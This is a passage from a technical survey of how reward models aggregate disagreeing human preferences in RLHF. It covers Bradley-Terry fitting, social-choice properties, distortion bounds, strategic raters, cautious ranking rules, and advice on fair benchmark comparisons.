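| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers Z to Y, but the best fit scores Y higher. X differs greatly from Y and Z in detail, so putting almost all the weight on detail increases the model's confidence in both comparisons with X. Y and Z differ so little that ranking them in the wrong order barely affects the loss. With several raters, the weights need no explicit limit, because every disputed comparison penalises large score gaps in both directions, which keeps them small.

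More flexible models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree $d$ uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen in practice.

Changing the data can help linear rewards respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy show that they do, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared responses are equally large and point evenly in all directions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues instead change the rule, constructing one for linear rewards that respects both unanimity and *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the group ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever some ranking can. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards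 in Alignment* (2026) obtains both properties with linear programming.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) defends current practice. It proves that if exactly one rater judges each pair, and every response has its own score, Bradley-Terry satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any response that beats all the others first. With several raters per pair, the developer can get the same result by keeping only the majority's answer. The fitted ranking then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

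With one rater per pair, however, the "majority" is that one rater. In the example with A, B and C, a majority of the population prefers A to both B and C. If a different random rater judges each pair, the data will show A beating both only 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% of cases the answers form a cycle and the scores tie. The theorem guarantees consistency with the recorded labels, which may not match the population's preferences.

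### How much average utility a rule can lose

The *distortion* of a rule is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case. Choosing A instead of B gives a ratio of 0.60/0.48, or 1.25. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the ratio can get for rules that learn from comparisons. They assume utilities between 0 and 1, unlimited data, and raters who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model:

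$$P(\text{a rater prefers } x \text{ to } y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big)$$

where $u$ is the rater's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably raters choose what they value more.

Under this model, raters choose less noisily when their preference is stronger, so the noise carries information about strength of preference. With $\beta = 5$, the 60 raters who value A by 0.2 more choose it 73% of the time, while the 40 who value B by 0.6 more choose B 95% of the time. Only 46% of all answers favour A, so Bradley-Terry training would pick B. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 7.8, the raters are reliable enough for A to win, which makes the average outcome worse because B has the higher average value across raters.

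Noise doesn't reveal everything, though. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and there are many responses. One is special: 20% of raters value it at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50-50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but with one comparison per rater no rule can tell which response is special. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

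$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.5 for $\beta = 5$ and 5 for $\beta = 10$. If the language model can move freely away from its starting point, the distortion of Bradley-Terry training is at most the square of this bound, or 6.4 for $\beta = 5$.

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the bound exactly. It skips the reward model and looks for a language model that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. Voting theorists call the resulting mixture of responses a *maximal lottery*. The proof uses the fact that a curve like $\sigma$ lies between two straight lines. If $U$ is average utility, then

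$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\,U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

Let $x$ come from the Nash model and $y$ from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least 0. Therefore, $U(y)/U(x)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the bound.

This guarantee concerns the worst case and the population as a whole. If the raters in our first example never make mistakes, Nash learning always gives A and leaves 40 people with nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups, and seeks one for each group by using information a chatbot has about its user. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) develops algorithms that minimise the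 worst-case loss for a given set of votes when utilities are linear in known features.

Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the language model has to stay close to its starting point. Their example has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and almost everyone values $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, but two people in 10,000 value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve $c$, so the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend on how often each beats $c$. Both rarely do, but $b$ gets the higher score because the two people who value it make it win slightly more often. If the language model almost never writes $c$ and can't move far enough from its starting point to begin writing it, training pushes the model towards $b$, whose average utility is 500 times lower than that of $a$.

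The example works only if the developer picks $c$ for comparison more than 20,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, although the model hardly ever writes it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They analyze a version of the usual training that caps the rewards. If the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's output, this method's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Otherwise, in a representative case, the loss grows in proportion to the logarithm of the mismatch. A developer can therefore avoid most of the danger by collecting comparisons on responses that the starting model writes.

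### Raters who misreport

Raters who know how a developer will combine their answers may gain by lying. In the example with three responses, B wins under Borda. If 25 of the 60 raters who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.575, below A's 0.6, and A wins instead. Each of the 60 gains 0.2, and each of the other 40 loses 0.6.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study rewards that are linear in known features. They prove that raters can manipulate methods designed to maximise average utility or the utility of the worst-off person. For one method that maximises average utility, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

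Ruling out manipulation altogether can also greatly reduce average utility. By a classic theorem in voting theory, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with $k$ raters, such a rule can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average utility.

One proposal is to fit a separate reward to each rater and take the median of each weight. If five raters' weights on length are −1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the mean is 0.06 and the median is 0.2. If the last rater pretends to have a weight of 6, the mean rises to 1.14 but the median stays at 0.2. Because the rewards are only estimates, raters still have a small incentive to lie, but it shrinks as each rater answers more questions.

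The median doesn't depend on how far a weight lies from the middle, which limits the effect of exaggeration but also of sincere strong feelings. In our first example, the median rater values A 0.2 more than B, so the median favours A. Developers also need to have many answers from each person and know who gave each one. Misreporting is probably a bigger risk when users or stakeholders vote than when paid contractors label responses to prompts they have no stake in.

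### Experiments with cautious rules

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the low-quantile rule on their distributional reward models, using the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier. They ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted utility instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The table shows how often each model ranked an unsafe response above a safe one, and how often it ranked the more helpful response higher for ordinary prompts.

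| Reward model and rule | Unsafe response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Histogram, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In both cases, the cautious rule reduced how often the unsafe response scored higher, and for the histogram model it more than halved the rate. Helpfulness accuracy was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. An ordinary model trained only on harmlessness scored the unsafe response higher 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, no better than guessing.

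The researchers did not train a language model with the cautious rule, so the results don't show how it would perform under optimisation. The test also suited the rule, because the two sets of instructions conflict over responses that are helpful but unsafe, which are the ones the developer wants to avoid. When people disagree over a joke or a political opinion, the same rule would suppress anything that a small minority dislikes.

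*MaxMin-RLHF* trained language models and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the model they started from. GPT-4 preferred the new answers 57.8% of the time by one user group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. Models trained with a single reward on unbalanced data did relatively poorly for the minority group. No members of the groups judged the answers, so the result depends on how well GPT-4 represents them.

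The worst-off rule also works less well where it is most needed. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the rule's scores for the minority get worse as the minority's share of the training data shrinks. The rule can protect a group only if that group's reward is estimated well.

### When a single average is enough

For many prompts, the choice of rule hardly matters. If A were worth 0.8 to 95 raters and 0 to the other five, its mean would be 0.76, and the mean, the majority, Borda and Bradley-Terry would all select A over B. Only the worst-off rule, Nash welfare and quantiles below 5% would select B.

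A single Bradley-Terry reward can also rank responses by average utility when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so, apart from some unusual distributions, if each rater's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption describes idiosyncratic taste reasonably well, but it fails when some responses are more divisive than others, as A is. They also prove that no method using only anonymous comparisons can recover the order of average utilities in every such case.

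*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that training on one reward makes good responses more common and improves the average result when the aim is stable, as in following instructions under a fixed policy. If the aim varies from user to user, it is better to keep a range of responses and choose among them after learning the user's aim. The proof compares ordinary training with an ideal system that always learns the aim and finds the best response, so it gives the most that could be gained by waiting to choose. In our first example, that gain is 0.12 per user, the difference between giving everyone B and letting each person choose.

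## Testing a method against a Bradley-Terry baseline

Compared with a Bradley-Terry reward model, a method that represents uncertainty could rank responses better, predict preference shares more closely, give more accurate error bars, or train a better language model. A gain of one kind doesn't guarantee the others, so a fair test starts with choosing which improvement to test.

| Claim | Held-out data | Measure |
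|---|---|---|
| Better order | New prompts, at least one label per pair | Accuracy |
| Better predicted shares | New prompts, preferably with two or more raters per pair | Squared error or log loss |
| Better error bars | New prompts with many raters per pair | How often the intervals contain the share, and how wide they are |
| Better trained model | Responses the trained models write | Choices by new raters |

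### Choosing the baseline

The baseline to beat is the preference share that a Bradley-Terry model predicts for each pair. The tests of calibrated ensembles rounded this share to 0 or 1, but here it should be left unrounded.

The baseline should also learn from every label, though developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues against this practice for classifiers in general, because a classifier already outputs a distribution and the spread of labels is a better target for it than a single label. A Bradley-Terry model can learn from every label without a new loss by treating each rater's label as a separate comparison.

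Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained both versions of the baseline and models that output a mean and a variance for each response. The table shows how well some of them predicted individual votes in PPE-Preference, a benchmark built from Arena users' choices. An outside language model supplied the "anchors", which are extra labels that mark whether each response passes a low and a high quality threshold.

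| Reward model | Accuracy, trained on MultiPref | Squared error | Accuracy, trained on HelpSteer3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 57.1% | 0.295 | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 59.3% | 0.236 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| Mean and variance | 57.7% | 0.242 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| Mean and variance, with anchors | 58.2% | 0.239 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

With MultiPref as training data, modelling the variance seems to cut the error by 0.05 if the baseline used majority labels. Against the baseline that used all labels, the gain disappears, and even the anchored model is slightly worse. (On RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear right answer, majority labels gave the better MultiPref baseline, with 75.9% accuracy against 71.7%.)

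The HelpSteer3 errors have another cause. The Bradley-Terry model's scores were too far apart. The model picked the right response 61% of the time, but its error was higher than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. If it had given the higher-scored response a probability of 61% in every pair, its error would have been 0.238, lower than that of any model in the table's last column. A fair test therefore divides the baseline's scores by one constant, chosen on separate pairs, before comparing probabilities. This leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

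A method that uses eight networks needs to be compared with a baseline that also uses eight. The simplest such baseline averages the predicted probabilities of eight Bradley-Terry models trained with different random seeds.

### Choosing what to hold out

Holding out random pairs leaves other pairs from the same prompts in the training data. If that data includes comparisons of A with B and B with C, predicting A against C is an easy test. Holding out whole prompts is a better test of how the model will perform on new text.

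Holding out raters tests whether the predictions apply to people outside the panel. This test matters most for methods that learn something about each rater. It requires a large panel, since even a fifth of MultiPref's raters would be only about 45 people.

The source of the responses matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only responses from the current language model, while benchmarks usually contain responses from other models. Accuracy on such benchmarks may be misleading.

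A comparison should test both methods on the same held-out pairs and report an error bar for the difference in their accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts with one pair each, and the methods choose different responses in 10% of the pairs. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

### The ceiling on accuracy

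Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A. A method that picks A will match a random rater's label 70% of the time, and no method can do better without knowing something about the rater. The next table shows how different predictions for this pair score on four measures.

| Predicted share for A | Accuracy against one label | Squared error against the true share | Average squared error against one label | Average squared error against five raters' share |
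|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.132 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.042 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.052 |
| 50% (ties broken at random) | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.082 |

Accuracy is the same for the first three predictions, so it can't show what a distribution adds. Squared error can, but its value is the same whether the 70% comes from a mixture of reward functions or from a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.85. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also calls accuracy ill-suited to its purpose and reports squared error.

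Two raters per pair are enough to find roughly where the ceiling lies for a whole data set. If two random raters agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, the highest possible accuracy against a random rater's label is between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The accuracy ceiling is lowest if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest if every pair splits them in the same proportion. For InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6%, the range is 73% to 84%. A reward model with 73% accuracy on such data might already be at the ceiling, or it might be 11 points below it.

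The average observed majority is a poorer guide because small groups look more united than they are. For example, if three people each vote by tossing a fair coin, the majority averages 75% of the vote.

A model can also be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right, without showing which pairs divide raters. If half the pairs split 90-10 and half split 50-50, a model is perfectly calibrated when it predicts 70% for the favourite in each 90-10 pair and 70% for either response in each 50-50 pair. But every prediction is off by 20 points, which gives a squared error of 0.04 against the true shares.

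### Noise in the observed shares

Nobody observes the true share $p$. A test uses the share $\hat p$ among $n$ raters, and if they are a random sample, a prediction $q$ has an average squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\hat p)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves this for its ensembles. The last term is the noise from having few raters, which is 0.042 when there are five raters and the true share is 70%.

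The noise is the same for every method, so on average it doesn't change which one has the lowest error, but it makes the relative difference between them look smaller. If two methods have true errors of 0.02 and 0.01, their measured errors with five raters are 0.062 and 0.052, so halving the true error looks like a 16% reduction.

With at least two raters per pair, an analyst can subtract an unbiased estimate of the noise:

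$$(q-\hat p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

Suppose four of five raters choose A and the model predicted 70%. The squared error is 0.01 and the estimated sampling noise is 0.04, so the corrected error is −0.03. A negative error makes no sense for one pair, but the average over many pairs is right. Without the correction, reducing the noise to 0.01 would take 21 raters per pair when the true share is 70%, and reducing it to 0.001 would take 210.

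If the aim is only to find out which of two methods is closer to the true preference shares, it is best to spread a fixed number of labels over as many pairs as possible, with one label each, because the noise cancels in the comparison. If one method always predicts a 70% share correctly and another is always off by ten points, about 340 independent labels put the difference two standard errors from zero. If the second method is off by only two points, it takes about 8,400.

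With only a few raters per test pair, a correct interval can appear wrong. Suppose a method's interval for the share of people who prefer one response is 55% to 85%, and the true share is 70%. The share among five raters will still fall outside the interval about a third of the time. The analyst can either recruit many raters for each test pair or widen the interval to allow for noise in the votes. The baseline for this test is a Bradley-Terry model with its own intervals, for instance from a Bayesian last layer.

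### How benchmarks treat disagreement

Most recent benchmarks avoid disagreement or remove it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) chose questions with checkable answers for *RewardBench 2* because they considered preference labels too subjective. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On safety, Malik and colleagues kept to conservative choices where users might disagree about what a chatbot should do.

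A "ties" section has 102 questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a gap between the two groups larger than the spread among the correct answers. The section penalises arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, but doesn't test whether a model can recognise answers people disagree about.

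Other benchmarks use discussion or better instructions to raise agreement. The three annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), all with PhDs, agreed on 63% of their first rankings of research reports and on about 85% after discussion. *Multimodal RewardBench* raised agreement by improving its instructions. Agreement on the original RewardBench is already very high. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had three annotators re-examine 50 of the items that the best models most often got wrong, and the agreement was 98%. Discussion and better instructions are sensible ways to get reliable answers, but a method that predicts disagreement has no advantage on data with so little of it.

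PPE-Preference keeps users' votes as they are, and scores on it are much lower than on RewardBench 2. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right response in 92% of pairs from RewardBench 2 but only 69% of those in PPE-Preference, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 93% and 65%. Lai and colleagues take this clustering of scores as a sign that accuracy is too crude a measure. The judges may also be close to the highest accuracy that disagreement among users allows, but this can't be checked with only one vote per pair.

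*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each question with a user whose requirements are known. A language model wrote one response to meet those requirements and one to ignore them, and human annotators judged both to be of high general quality. The best reward model chose the response written to meet the requirements 76% of the time. This tests whether a model can serve one person, not whether it can predict how a group will split. None of these benchmarks scores predicted shares, so a test of shares still needs data sets with several labels per pair, such as MultiPref.

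### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

A benchmark score is useful to a developer if higher-scoring reward models also lead to better responses. Malik, Lai, Ma and their colleagues all measured this link, as did *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which introduces the CARE benchmark. Each study used a set of reward models to choose responses or to train a language model by reinforcement learning, then rated the results.

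| Benchmark | Reward models | Use | Correlation with quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best of 16 responses | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.38 |
| HelpSteer3 | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| PPE-Preference | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 |
| M-RewardBench (multilingual) | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Weaker than 0.32 |
| CARE | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Above 0.77 |
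| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Best of 16 responses | 0.26 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |

Benchmarks predict how well a reward model selects among responses better than they predict how well it works for training a language model. When Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 of their reward models, those with very low benchmark scores tended to give poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. However, reward models did much worse, even with top benchmark scores, if they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own base model.

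Lai and colleagues found a case where benchmark accuracy didn't reveal a problem with using a reward model for training. Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. Both reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response, and RRM-32B more often chose the right one for reasons that didn't match a reference explanation. A score that requires both the right choice and matching reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained models' quality.

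The low correlations for accuracy depend heavily on that one failure, which accuracy missed even though it was the most important case. Accuracy was informative for the other six reward models, where its correlations with the quality of the trained model range from 0.65 to 0.81, based on the published figures.

The figures for Personalized RewardBench are weaker evidence than they appear. With six reward models, chance would produce a rank correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues describe the rankings as robust because each accuracy has a margin of error of only about three points, but several of the six models differ by less than that. The judge of the final responses also used the user requirements that defined the benchmark's right answers, which would favour this benchmark over the older ones in the comparison.

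Better predicted probabilities don't guarantee a better trained model either. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared methods on 12 simulated control tasks. The reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted held-out preferences, but the controllers trained on them performed about equally well.

Claims about the trained model therefore need a direct test. Fang and colleagues ran one with another reward model as the judge. The anchored models did best, while language models trained with majority-label Bradley-Terry or with an unanchored variance soon deteriorated. But a judge that gives one score per response can't show whether a method serves people who disagree with the majority. Testing that requires new raters to compare the two trained models' responses, and the report should include both the average result and how many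 raters each model serves badly. The two models should also have drifted equally far from their starting point, because a reward with larger gaps between responses moves a language model further under the same penalty.

### Signs that a gain comes from something else

Several features of a published comparison suggest that the method itself may not explain the gain.

- The baseline loses to a model that anyone can download. In Ma and colleagues' tests, two personalised methods beat a fine-tuned Bradley-Terry model by about six to ten points in two of three subject areas. An off-the-shelf single-score model with 1 billion parameters beat all five fine-tuned models, which had 8 billion, in every area.
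- Only the new method received extra information, such as anchor labels or a description of the user. A Bradley-Terry model could learn from the anchor labels too.
- The researchers tuned only their own method. Eight of the 18 best reward models in one of Malik and colleagues' comparisons had trained for two passes over the data, although one is standard, so training length alone can matter.
- The method uses several networks and the baseline one, or the gain is no larger than the difference between two training runs of the baseline.
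- The researchers removed raters or pairs with unusual answers before testing. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A and a filter drops half of the other 30, the ceiling on accuracy rises from 70% to 82% with no change in any model.
- The filter kept raters who agreed with the method's own scores. The test then partly measures the filter.
- The judge helped to create the answers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote Lai and colleagues' reference explanations and decided whether other models' reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons on all three benchmarks.
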